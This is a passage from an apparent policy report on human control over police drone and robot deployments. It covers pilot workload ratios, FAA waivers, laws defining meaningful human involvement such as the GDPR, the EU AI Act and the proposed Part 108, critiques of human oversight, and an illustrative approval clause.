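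American police have a financial reason to let each pilot fly more than one drone. Skydio modelled a mid-sized city with 18 drones at five sites. With one pilot for each drone in flight, the city would need an average of three pilots on duty, or about 15 in total to cover the week, who would account for roughly 40% of the programme's cost. Letting each pilot fly up to four drones would cut the average on duty to two and the programme's total cost by 10%. Most of the savings would come at peak hours, when calls are also most likely to overlap.

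Skydio sells the drones and the software, so it has an interest in these figures. But its presenters made a reasonable case that the extra workload is usually small. Banerjee said that when a pilot flies several drones, their flights usually overlap for only a minute or two, while one drone flies home and another sets out. The software handles both journeys, and the pilot has only one scene to watch. In Charlton's *Multi-Drone Operations*, the lead drone pilot of the Las Vegas police calls the automatic return flight "a huge stress reliever".

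Other uses demand more of the pilot. Banerjee described pilots working two calls at once, such as a suspect inside a house and a person with a weapon elsewhere, though he advised against chasing two stolen cars. He also encouraged agencies to send drones to low-priority calls they now skip, since a pilot could break off if something urgent came up. Agencies would then use the time automation saves to fly more missions, each of which would need its own approval and monitoring.

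Charlton, who works in marketing at Skydio, concedes that "the model breaks" if extra drones add work faster than the system can remove it. She also reports that by February 2026 the software had kept Skydio drones out of each other's way more than 4,500 times, with no reported failures. That is good evidence that the drones won't collide, but it doesn't show that anyone was paying attention to the footage.

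### The ratios that regulators allow

By March 2026, 14 agencies had waivers that let one pilot fly up to four drones. Thirteen are police or sheriffs' departments, including those of New York, San Francisco, Omaha and Brookhaven, and the other is a New York electricity utility (DroneXL, 2026). Skydio's *Part 107 Certificate of Waiver* summarises the terms for Las Vegas, where the drones must normally stay below 200 feet and within three miles.

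Private firms have obtained similar or higher limits. A security company in Kansas City is allowed to have one pilot oversee four drones across several states, according to DroneLife's *Titan Protection Receives FAA Approval for One-to-Many Drone Operations* (2026), and Sunflower Labs, which makes security drones, has permission for six. FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2026) for the security firm Enhanced Patrol also allows six, but requires an electronic observer in the same operations centre as the pilot. FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) sets the highest limit, allowing Skydio itself to fly up to 20.

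| Waiver holder | Drones per pilot | Type of flying |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas police | 4 | Emergency response at low altitude |
| Twelve other police and sheriffs' departments | 4 | Emergency response at low altitude |
| Titan Protection | 4 | Private security in several states |
| Sunflower Labs | 6 | Private security |
| Enhanced Patrol | 6 | Planned routes inside a fixed boundary, with an observer alongside the pilot |
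| Skydio | 20 | Planned routes inside a site's boundary, with no hovering over bystanders |

The limit of 20 would be a poor precedent for police. Skydio's drones must follow planned routes within the site and may not hover over people who aren't involved in the operation. A police drone responding to an emergency flies an unplanned route and often hovers over people for as long as the incident lasts.

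None of these numbers comes from a test of whether a pilot can oversee what the drones film. The FAA's concern is air safety. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, by Player and Stoltz, reports that the FAA's central question about workload is how a pilot can supervise several aircraft "without decreasing safety". Skydio supplies a document that answers the FAA's questions about multi-drone flights, and the police agency emails it to the FAA with three other documents. The certificate for 20 drones requires alerts for a lost connection or a breached boundary but sets no limit on the pilot's workload. A police chief who cites a waiver as proof of adequate oversight is therefore citing an assessment of air safety.

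The ratios also count only drones in flight. Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver* explains that six Sunflower Labs drones in the air can serve at least 18 installed systems, because each drone spends much of the day charging. A pilot responsible for 18 sites may have to judge alerts from all of them, and a limit on drones in flight doesn't account for the attention needed to do this and approve flights.

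### Planning with a fixed ratio

Some planners build the ratio of humans to robots into a mathematical model, which they use to decide how many of each to send from each base. Khatim and Arief (2026), in *Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities*, do this for security at Saudi oil facilities. They use the model to find the cheapest set of command centres that covers every site, responds fast enough and keeps at least a minimum number of humans per robot. They ran it under three scenarios, using real locations but invented costs and demands.

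| Scenario | Robots allowed per human | Robots used | Humans used | Robots per human in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 3 | 207 | 149 | 1.4 |
| Balanced | 5 | 229 | 127 | 1.8 |
| Future | 10 | 256 | 98 | 2.6 |

Costs fell by 27% between the first scenario and the last, probably mostly because the scenarios made robots up to 20% cheaper and changed how much human work each site needed. Khatim and Arief attribute the saving to the looser limit on robots per human, but this is doubtful because even the last plan had only 2.6 robots for each human, which would have met the strictest limit of 3.

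A city council could still use such a model to find out what a stricter ratio would cost. But the model takes the ratio as given, so it can't show whether one person can supervise three robots, or ten. If police planners enter a vendor's figure, the plan will look rigorous but still depend on that figure.

### Three ways to limit the workload

The simplest rule is a fixed ratio, such as no more than two drones in flight per pilot. An inspector can check it from flight logs, and an agency can't reinterpret it during a busy week. But it ignores how much work each drone requires. Two car chases are too much for one pilot, while four drones flying home on their own may be easy to oversee. The ratio in Tempe was one to one. Agencies also tend to treat a fixed ratio as the normal staffing level, so a limit meant for quiet nights ends up applying on busy ones such as New Year's Eve.

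Another option is for each agency to test how many drones its pilots can oversee. Pilots could work a simulated shift based on the previous year's busiest night, with planted problems such as a drone at the wrong address. The agency would add drones until the pilots began to miss too many problems, then set the limit below that point. Skydio already offers a simulator in which pilots can practise with up to four drones.

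A tested ratio reflects the agency's own software and staff, but it is easy to get wrong. People concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, and a one-hour exercise won't reproduce the boredom of a ten-hour shift. A small test is weak evidence, because a pilot who caught all 20 planted problems could still miss as many as 14% of such problems in the long run. A software update can make the result obsolete. If the vendor designs the test, it may measure collisions and lost connections but not whether the pilot noticed whom the drone was filming.

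The remaining option is to limit simultaneous demands. A rule might let each person handle only one matter that needs judgment at a time, whether a recommendation awaiting an answer, a drone filming a scene or a drone following someone. Drones flying to or from a call by themselves wouldn't count. The rule would allow the short overlaps that Banerjee described but prohibit one person from handling two chases at once. It would also encourage agencies to share work between pilots. In the example of four independent robots, one person faces more than one demand 26% of the time, but two people sharing the same robots face more than two demands only 5% of the time.

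This limit addresses the real problem most directly, but it is the hardest to enforce. Nobody can count a demand until somebody notices it, and the longest waits in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment came from unnoticed problems. An agency could also define demands so narrowly that a drone hovering over a house for an hour never counted as one. The safest definition would count every drone filming people, whether or not its software has raised an alert.

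It would make sense to manage each shift using the limit on simultaneous demands, and to add a fixed maximum, set by testing, that applies even when a shift seems quiet. The agency also has to decide in advance what happens when demands exceed the available staff. New recommendations can wait for another approver, unless a standing authorization covers them. A drone that is already filming is harder to handle, because leaving it to hover continues the surveillance without supervision. If no second pilot can take over, the drone should normally fly home, even though the police may lose sight of someone they had good reason to watch.

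## How existing laws define human control

Lawmakers have already specified what a human must do when software scores a borrower, a robot carries groceries along a pavement or a taxi drives itself. They did not write these laws with police deployments in mind, and several of the laws exempt the police. The wording is still worth borrowing because it shows which parts of human control a law can define precisely and which parts lawmakers left vague.

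Laws on automated decisions define human control mostly by whether a person really made the decision, while laws on machines define it mostly by whether someone can step in before the machine hurts anyone. The results for case A (a gunshot alert recommends a drone flight to an address) and case B (a forecast recommends an area for a ground robot to patrol tonight) are very different under these two kinds of law.

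### Whether a person really decided

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and consent. The GDPR does not cover police work, which falls under the separate Law Enforcement Directive. Article 11 of that directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions. That law must at least let the person obtain human intervention.

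Both laws apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. In their 2018 guidelines on Article 22, European data protection regulators said human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The human must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. The regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, under which a single perfunctory click by an officer would make a decision partly human and put it outside the law.

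A pilot in case A would meet this standard by reading the alert, checking it against the day's event permits and then launching or refusing. A pilot under orders to launch on every confirmed alert would not meet it, because that pilot has no authority to change anything. The commander in case B has hours to consider the relevant data and can easily meet the standard if allowed to choose a different area.

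Having a human make the final decision may not be enough if that person simply follows the software. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to banks. A bank had refused a loan, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise lose their protection whenever one company calculated the score and another made the decision.

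Case A divides the work in the same way, since a vendor classifies the noise and the police launch the drone. If pilots launched on practically every alert, a court might treat the alert as the real decision. But it would need evidence beyond the approval rate, because careful and careless pilots could have the same rate. The ruling also concerned a score attached to a named borrower, whereas a gunshot alert doesn't name anyone.

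The United Kingdom has since replaced its versions of both provisions. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same wording applies to the police and everyone else. The Act does not define "meaningful", but whoever applies the test must consider how far profiling, meaning automated assessment of a person's characteristics, produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular arrangements do or do not count as meaningful human involvement.

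The law now lets British police make more decisions without human involvement. The Act still bans such decisions when they are significant and based on sensitive data, such as biometrics or someone's religion, unless the person consents or a law requires or authorises the decision. For other significant decisions based on personal data, the police must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The police can skip these safeguards where necessary to avoid prejudicing crime prevention, among other reasons, as long as they reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement "as soon as reasonably practicable". That review would do little in case A, because the drone would probably have filmed the address by then.

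The same section contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process has no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". If a drone launches after 30 seconds unless an officer cancels, the decision would not count as entirely automated under this test, even if the officer was away during the countdown. Under the police test, the officer would have to take some meaningful part in the decision. An officer who studied the alert and deliberately let the countdown run might qualify, although the drone would have launched anyway. The UK police test therefore depends on the quality of the human's involvement, and meeting it doesn't establish whether the human is in the loop or on it.

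British public bodies have had to work out for themselves what "meaningful" involves. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide that London's local-government technology office produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, concludes that human review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". It also distinguishes between human involvement that can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and review that can be a legal duty in itself. A police force could satisfy lawyers that its decisions aren't solely automated by having someone approve drone flights, but still have nobody to review complaints about those flights.

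California's privacy regulator wrote the most concrete definition. Its rules on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business escapes the rules if a human is involved, and the human must:

- know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision;
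- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules cover businesses and decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care, so they would not bind a police department. But an inspector could still apply the three conditions to a drone desk. A pilot who doesn't know whether "confirmed" means that a reviewer heard the recording or that a patrol car found shell casings does not meet the first condition. A commander who approves twelve patrols with one click does not meet the second, unless they looked into each patrol beforehand. The conditions improve on the causal definition of in-the-loop control, which the single click satisfies.

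The California definition sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. A pilot handling three incidents could glance at a fourth alert and sincerely claim to have analysed it. Academic accounts of oversight also require the reviewer to have a motive to refuse when refusal is right, but the California rules do not.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead regulates the product. Companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary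 competence, training and authority" and to support them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require prior approval. An agency could launch a drone automatically on every gunshot alert and still comply, if a trained person could override the launch and bring the drone back. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that identifies people in a crowd by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt the police from this requirement as disproportionate.

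These duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending regulation that postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for the systems that concern police deployment, listed in the Act's Annex III, is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

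Annex III includes systems that classify emergency calls, and systems that dispatch or set priorities for "emergency first response services, including by police". Software that proposes sending a first-responder drone to a shooting seems to fit. The dispatch wording doesn't depend on anyone having called, so a vendor would have a weak case for excluding software because it responds to a gunshot detector instead of a call. A vendor might also argue that a camera is not a response service, which is more plausible for a drone that only watches than for one that delivers a defibrillator. Vendors can also claim an exemption for software that does narrow preparatory work without materially influencing decisions, but a system whose purpose is to propose flights would be unlikely to qualify.

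Case B is probably not covered. The Annex's entries on policing concern people: the risk that someone will become a victim or reoffend, the reliability of evidence, and profiling during an investigation. The forecast in case B scores streets instead. One entry refers to the past criminal behaviour of "natural persons or groups", and a campaigner might argue that the residents of a neighbourhood are a group, but that argument is weak if the software only counts reported break-ins. The Act separately bans some predictions that a person will commit a crime, but under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, place-based prediction is in principle outside the ban.

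The EU's main law on human oversight would probably apply to the gunshot drone but not to the patrol forecast, although the forecast has far more influence over whom the police watch. The law could also apply to the forecast if it used data about individuals. For example, a model that raised a street's score because a particular ex-prisoner had moved there would be assessing that person through their address.

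### Decisions about people and decisions about places

The data protection laws have the same gap, for a more basic reason. They protect a "data subject", meaning an identified or identifiable person. In the UK Act, a decision is significant only "in relation to a data subject", and each safeguard requires a person who can receive information, object and ask for human intervention. When a commander in case B accepts a recommended area, there is no such person yet. Several hundred people will walk past the robot that night, but none of them can contest the decision, because it was not about any of them.

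Case A is closer to the legal threshold. The alert gives an address, which may well identify a household, and the drone will film whoever is there. But the law would still require a significant effect, which in the British police version must also be adverse. A two-minute flight that finds nothing probably falls short, but several hours of drones flying in relay over one back garden might qualify. Once an operator tells the drone to follow a man leaving the house, the operator has clearly made a decision about a person, even if nobody knows his name. The protection therefore becomes stronger during the deployment, after the decision to send the drone.

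Once the robot arrives, police still need legal grounds to stop or arrest anyone, and data protection law still restricts what they do with the footage. These rules make the gap harmless in any single encounter, but place-based decisions add up. Someone who lives on the robot's route may pass it every evening for six months, leaving a fairly complete record of when they go out and with whom. The law never required a human to decide on these deployments, because no single night's deployment had a significant effect on that person.

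A British case suggests a different source of protection, the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. This right applies whether or not a decision is automated or aimed at a particular person. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition cameras at public events and on shopping streets. In 2020 the Court of Appeal relied on that right to rule the deployments unlawful, partly because the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

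Officers had chosen all of those locations. Under the Policing Project's proposed provision, the force had a human in the loop for deployment. It still lost the case because nobody had set criteria for choosing the locations. For case B, this implies that police in Britain may need published criteria for patrol areas, whether the areas come from a commander or a forecast. The ruling may not extend to ordinary cameras, which, unlike facial recognition, don't take a biometric measurement of everyone who passes. Even so, it directly addresses where police deploy technology, which none of the laws on automated decisions does.

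A local rule can avoid the gap by regulating the decision to send a robot where it will record people, without requiring proof that the decision concerned any of them.

### Stepping in when a machine goes wrong

Laws on machines apply wherever the machine is, but they have their own limitation, which the proposed US drone rule, Part 108, illustrates. The rule would allow routine flights beyond the operator's sight without individual waivers. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025, and *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the final version was still under federal review.

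The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two positions. An operations supervisor is responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. Flight coordinators oversee the aircraft directly and intervene "to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Neither needs a pilot's certificate. The proposal's preamble, which DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes at length, calls the supervisor the "final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all the aircraft. The proposal also moves much of the responsibility from individuals to the organisation that employs them.

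Coordinators would have less control over the drone than today's police pilots. The preamble rules out "pilot-in-the-loop designs that rely on manual control", such as joysticks, and permits buttons and touchscreens for simple commands like a change of height or heading. According to DLA Piper (2025), industry groups and many drone operators objected that this would effectively end traditional piloting. The restriction affects human control over destinations less than it seems to, because a coordinator needs only one button to send a drone home. But officers who take manual control in a chase could not do so with a drone built to these rules.

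It is unclear whether every flight would need a coordinator. DroneXL reads the proposal as requiring one only if the manufacturer's instructions do. Under that reading, the FAA could accept a drone that flies with nobody watching it. The FAA's summary says that certificated operators, who run the higher-risk flights, must have a coordinator, and it mentions no such exception. But a summary could omit an exception that appears in the full proposal, so an agency should wait for the final text before relying on either reading.

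Part 108 is the only one of these laws that deals directly with workload. Section 108.210(b) bars a coordinator from managing more drones than they can safely handle, and Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025) explains that this applies in emergencies as well as normal conditions. Unlike a fixed ratio, this limit allows fewer drones per coordinator on busy nights, but someone has to decide how many are safe. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* reports that the manufacturer's manual would state the ratio of drones to coordinators, so the first estimate would come from a company that sells drones. The FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones at once case by case.

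Under the remaining personnel rules, coordinators need only five hours' experience on the particular model within the past 12 months. They may work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' rest in every 24, which guards against exhaustion but not boredom.

An agency that launched a drone automatically on every gunshot alert in case A could comply with all of this if a coordinator was on duty to deal with a lost signal or an approaching helicopter. Nobody would have to consider whether the flight was justified. Agencies would have to record each flight's purpose, path, destination and assigned staff, which would help anyone investigating a particular flight. They would not have to record refused recommendations, which is also true under the Policing Project's provision. The proposal also forbids flights over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts and crowded parks, to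 keep drones from falling on people. This ban would incidentally keep drones away from some protests.

Part 108 does not cover Case B's ground robot or many police drones. Nilsson lists flights under Part 91, which public agencies commonly use, among the exceptions. The proposal includes a "civic interest" permit for public safety work with up to 25 aircraft, but it requires a government contract. Pilot Institute says the FAA does not intend it to replace the authorizations that public agencies already hold. The permit looks more suitable for a contractor that flies on a city's behalf. In its *APA Comments* (2025), the privacy group EPIC urged the FAA to consider surveillance as well as safety.

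The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, is closer to case B. It introduces requirements for "autonomous mobile machinery", which moves and works without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, the manufacturer must provide a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information remotely, including alerts about present or approaching danger. The information must give that person a "full and accurate view" of what the machine is doing and where. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is off.

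That last requirement is the most useful part for a police rule, because it makes human supervision a technical precondition. An agency can't leave the supervisor's post empty by switching the system off, though it could still seat somebody there who never looked at the alerts. The supervisory function is also deliberately limited to stopping and restarting the machine or moving it to a safe position. In case B, the supervisor could halt a patrol robot that was about to hit a pram, but the function would not cover the choice of area.

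The regulation exempts machinery specially designed for the police, but it would still apply to a general security robot that a police force bought. Robots with onboard AI might have faced two sets of safety rules, but the May 2026 deal to amend the AI Act promised "no overlapping rules for machinery product safety", as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports.

American states have also defined human control for the small robots that deliver food along pavements. Washington's 2019 law lets a company run one only while an operator is "controlling or monitoring" its navigation and operation. Monitoring is enough, and the law sets no limit on how many robots one operator may watch. Florida requires less, defining a delivery robot as one that can work "with or without the active control or monitoring" of a person.

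Florida's definition of the operator covers whoever controls or monitors the robot's navigation and expressly excludes anyone who "only arranges for and dispatches" the service. This is sensible for a delivery robot, because the customer picks the destination and sending a delivery to one house and not the next wrongs nobody. In case B, the same definition would make the technician who monitors the robot's navigation the operator and exempt the commander who decided which neighbourhood it would film. Both states' laws concern devices that carry goods, so they would not cover a police patrol robot, but a city attorney looking for a ready-made definition of "operator" could easily start there.

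California's testing regulations for driverless cars require more of the remote operator, defined as someone outside the driver's seat who "engages and monitors the autonomous vehicle" and holds the right class of driving licence. The company must train its remote operators and maintain a communication link that reports the car's location and status. A remote operator may be able to drive the car or bring it to a safe stop, but the definition doesn't require either ability. In 2025 the state proposed separate categories for people who drive the car remotely and people who only give it guidance.

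Under these terms, a qualified person who starts a drone and watches its progress would be its remote operator in case A, even if software chose the address. Someone who started the patrol robot in case B would also be its remote operator.

A related California law from 2024, AB 1777, gives emergency officials some control over where driverless cars go. Since July 2026, they have been able to send a driverless-car company a message that marks out an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The lawmakers had fires and crash scenes in mind, where stalled robotaxis had blocked fire engines.

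This would transfer well to police robots. A city could let an official outside the drone unit mark out the route of a march and require every drone to start leaving within a fixed time. In case A, this would deal with a gathering nobody knew about when the approver consented. In case B, the official could remove the robot from outside a mosque before prayers. But a drone can film a crowd in two minutes, so a police version would need a shorter limit or an order to turn the camera away at once.

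### Open standards and fixed requirements

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have defended the vague wording on the ground that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. The wording is workable within the department because senior officials review certain new weapons before development and again before use, and must decide what is appropriate for each one. If a city required "a reasonable degree of control" but had no reviewer, nobody would be responsible for deciding what that meant, and the same deployment could pass or fail depending on who was asked.

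The table shows what each text specifies about the human. "Capacity" means how much one person may handle at once, and a dash means the text does not settle the point. None of the texts requires anyone to have a good reason for sending the robot to a particular place.

| Text | Presence | Competence | Authority | Information | Timing | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as regulators read it | A person takes a real part in the decision | Able to change the decision | To change the decision | All relevant data | – | – |
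| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Human intervention on request, where a law allows automated decisions | – | – | – | – | – |
| UK test for police | "Meaningful" involvement | – | – | – | Prompt reconsideration if police skip the safeguards | – |
| California privacy rules | A human reviewer | Can interpret and use the output | To make or change the decision | The output and anything else relevant | – | – |
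| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Assigned overseers | Training; awareness of automation bias | To override and stop | The system's limits and how to read its output | Able to step in during use | Two people for biometric matches |
| Part 108 (proposed) | Supervisor and, at least for certificated flights, a coordinator | Five hours on the model | To intervene for safety | – | Limits on working hours | No more drones than one person can safely handle |
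| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervisory function must be on | – | To stop, restart or move to safety | Full view of the machine, with alerts | Alerts before danger where possible | – |
| Washington delivery robots | Operator controls or monitors | – | – | – | While the robot operates | – |
| California driverless cars, with AB 1777 | Remote operator | Driving licence and training | Officials can clear an area | Location and status | Two minutes to redirect the fleet | – |
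| US military phrase | "Appropriate" human judgment | – | – | – | – | – |

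## Writing a rule for a reasonable degree of operator control

A city can borrow wording from these laws, but none of them covers the choice of a place to film, so the core of a police rule has to be new. Its drafters must decide how much to specify in advance. The rule could require "reasonable control" and leave courts to define it. It could set exact requirements, with a named approver and a maximum number of drones per pilot. Or it could set a result, such as catching 80% of bad recommendations, and let each agency choose how to achieve it.

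### An open standard, a precise rule or a target

Lawyers call an open requirement like "reasonable control" a standard and a precise one a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to write, because somebody has to work out beforehand what the law will require. Standards cost more to use, because everyone bound by them has to guess what they mean and a court then has to decide. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

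Drone dispatch seems better suited to a specific rule than to a standard such as "reasonable control". A programme like Brookhaven's handles about 1,700 calls a year, and a pilot with ten seconds to decide can't ask a lawyer what is reasonable. The city would have to write a rule only once, whereas a standard would leave pilots guessing on every flight. Courts would also have to define the standard case by case. People filmed from 200 feet may never find out, and those who do may struggle to prove harm, so "reasonable control" could stay undefined for years.

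The case for a standard is that precise rules often fail to achieve their purpose, as a fixed ratio of drones to pilots does when it permits two simultaneous chases. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* adds that a regulator who waits to see what agencies do can learn what it costs them to take care and set more suitable requirements. But agencies that guessed the requirements wrong then have to pay to adjust. A small department that had trained two pilots and then learned it needed three would find that expense much harder to bear than New York's police would.

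American presidents have favored targets, which lawyers call performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* reports that Barack Obama's 2011 order on regulation told agencies to use them whenever feasible. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to override the system, but *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that regulators are poorly placed to verify that ability. Targets are particularly attractive here because a catch rate would show whether approvers actually use it.

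*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), by the law professor Cary Coglianese, explains how targets fail. Volkswagen evaded American emissions limits for seven years. When regulators required medicine containers that were hard for children to open, adults struggled with them too, and many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. An approver could likewise achieve a perfect catch rate by refusing every recommendation, so the law would also have to limit how many good recommendations approvers refuse. Even then, the target would work only for errors that somebody can identify, so it would be usable for gunshot alerts (case A) but nearly useless for patrol areas (case B).

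Requiring a result can be close to requiring a particular way of achieving it. The Mercatus Center quotes a 1988 opinion in which the court observed that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. Similarly, a duty to catch alerts caused by licensed fireworks is close to a duty to put event permits on the approver's screen. A city can combine precise rules for who must act and when, an open standard for whether the reasons for a deployment were good enough, and targets for catching errors that testers can plant and count.

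### Green's case against relying on oversight

A well-drafted rule will still fail if people can't do what it requires. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it. All 41 rest on the assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm, but Green concludes that nearly all of the evidence is against it.

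People make mistakes both when they follow algorithms and when they overrule them. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often depart from the risk scores used in bail decisions, but mostly to detain people whose scores favored release. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green thinks the job itself is part of the problem, because an agency buys an algorithm that predicts better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to check the predictions.

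If oversight doesn't work, requiring it does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts the blame to the person overseeing it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that even perfect overseers would not solve this problem, since their success would make it harder to argue that the police shouldn't use the system at all.

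Green would therefore make agencies justify the algorithm before they use it. An agency would publish a report showing that the software suits the decision and that people can oversee it, based on experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. His local model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology.

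Green would give an algorithm a larger role the more trustworthy it is and the less discretion the decision needs. Case B needs a great deal of discretion, so unless someone shows that the forecast is reliable, Green would have the commander choose without it. He lists predictive policing among the uses that lawmakers should ban. He would find a gunshot detector that had passed rigorous public tests much more acceptable, and he warns that too much human involvement can make such decisions worse. But to decide whether to film a street, the approver also has to weigh the prediction that someone fired a gun against, say, the presence of a festival crowd, and Green would not leave such balancing to software.

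Green's evidence is weaker for drone dispatch than for bail. A judge who overrules a risk score is mostly substituting another prediction, whereas an approver may know a decisive fact that the software doesn't have, such as a fireworks permit. Green himself cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reported a field experiment in selective college admissions in which the choice between two model scores did not systematically sway reviewers' decisions. That result counts against the idea that experts simply follow the score, though the researchers caution that it doesn't show the reviewers were overseeing the model.

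The charge that oversight legitimizes bad systems is harder to answer. A council that hears "a human approves every flight" may well stop asking whether it wants the flights. The best response is to follow Green's order, in which the council decides whether to allow the software before anyone discusses who approves its recommendations. His demand for proof, applied strictly, would halt deployments recommended by software almost everywhere, since nobody seems to have measured how well police approvers perform. Halting them would do little harm in case B but could delay help to a victim in case A, so a short trial, with planted errors and an end date, is a reasonable way to get the evidence.

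### Saying what the human is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers add people to automated systems carelessly, whether or not people should be making the decisions. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists, dating back to 1951, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers expect combining consistent software with flexible people to give them both strengths, and overlook the failures that the combination creates. The captain of the USS *John S. McCain*, for example, had learned to distrust the ship's glitchy navigation system and often ran it in a backup mode, which switched off safeguards that might have prevented the collision. Drone pilots could similarly learn to distrust a detector with many false alarms and start dismissing real shootings.

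"Humans in the Loop" recommends stating the human's role, considering the setting and regulating the people and machines as one system. It lists nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, giving reasons, taking responsibility, slowing a system down and keeping a person employed. The role determines what the person needs. Someone who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, which is unnecessary for someone who is there only to absorb blame.

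Requiring "reasonable control" over robot dispatch leaves unclear which of two conflicting purposes the approver serves. A city might want the approver to slow the police down, since privacy scholars have long argued that surveillance does more harm as it becomes more efficient. Or it might want the approver to catch mistakes. A ten-second approval would fail the first purpose but meet the second. It makes more sense for approvers to catch mistakes and answer for their decisions, and for the council to limit the amount of surveillance directly, through the purposes and places it allows.

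Crootof and colleagues point to the regulation of railways, nuclear plants and medical devices as models for regulating a whole system. American rules for automatic train control cover the operator's attention, the placement of controls and the number of colours on a display, which may not exceed seven. Companies must also write down what they assume about human performance, so that someone can later compare it with what happened.

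A city council has no equivalent of a railway agency to write such rules, and the nuclear guidelines on control-room design alone run to 563 pages. Crootof and colleagues concede that the burden of doing this properly may outweigh the benefit of having a human in the loop, and that other tools, such as audits or minimum accuracy standards for purchases, may work better. They also doubt that adding a human to police facial recognition would make the police more accountable or address racism. The same is probably true of drones. A council can still set out the essential requirements in two pages, require accuracy data in the purchase contract, and leave screen design to state guidance.

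### An illustrative provision

The draft rule below is an illustration. No legislature or agency has adopted it, and its numbers are starting points for debate. It assumes a council has already approved the software and the purposes for which police may use robots. The rule would open by stating that the human's role is to refuse deployments that the known facts don't justify and to answer for those that go ahead.

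> **Clause 1: Prior approval.** When software recommends that a robot go to a place, divert to a new task, follow someone or stay beyond its approved time, the robot may not do so until an approver decides that it should. If the approver does not answer, the recommendation passes to another approver or lapses. Approval to follow someone lasts ten minutes.

Deployment decisions determine whom the police film. The approver must decide about the deployment itself, because an agency might count some other human act as the approval, such as a reviewer confirming gunfire. The clause covers every deployment that software recommends, whoever enters the address, because an agency might also have an officer type in the address the software supplied and classify the flight as manual.

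The draft ties approval to the robot's departure because an approval attached to the dispatch entry could come after takeoff. Firehouse's *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls* (2025) describes a product designed to launch drones before call details reach the dispatch system.

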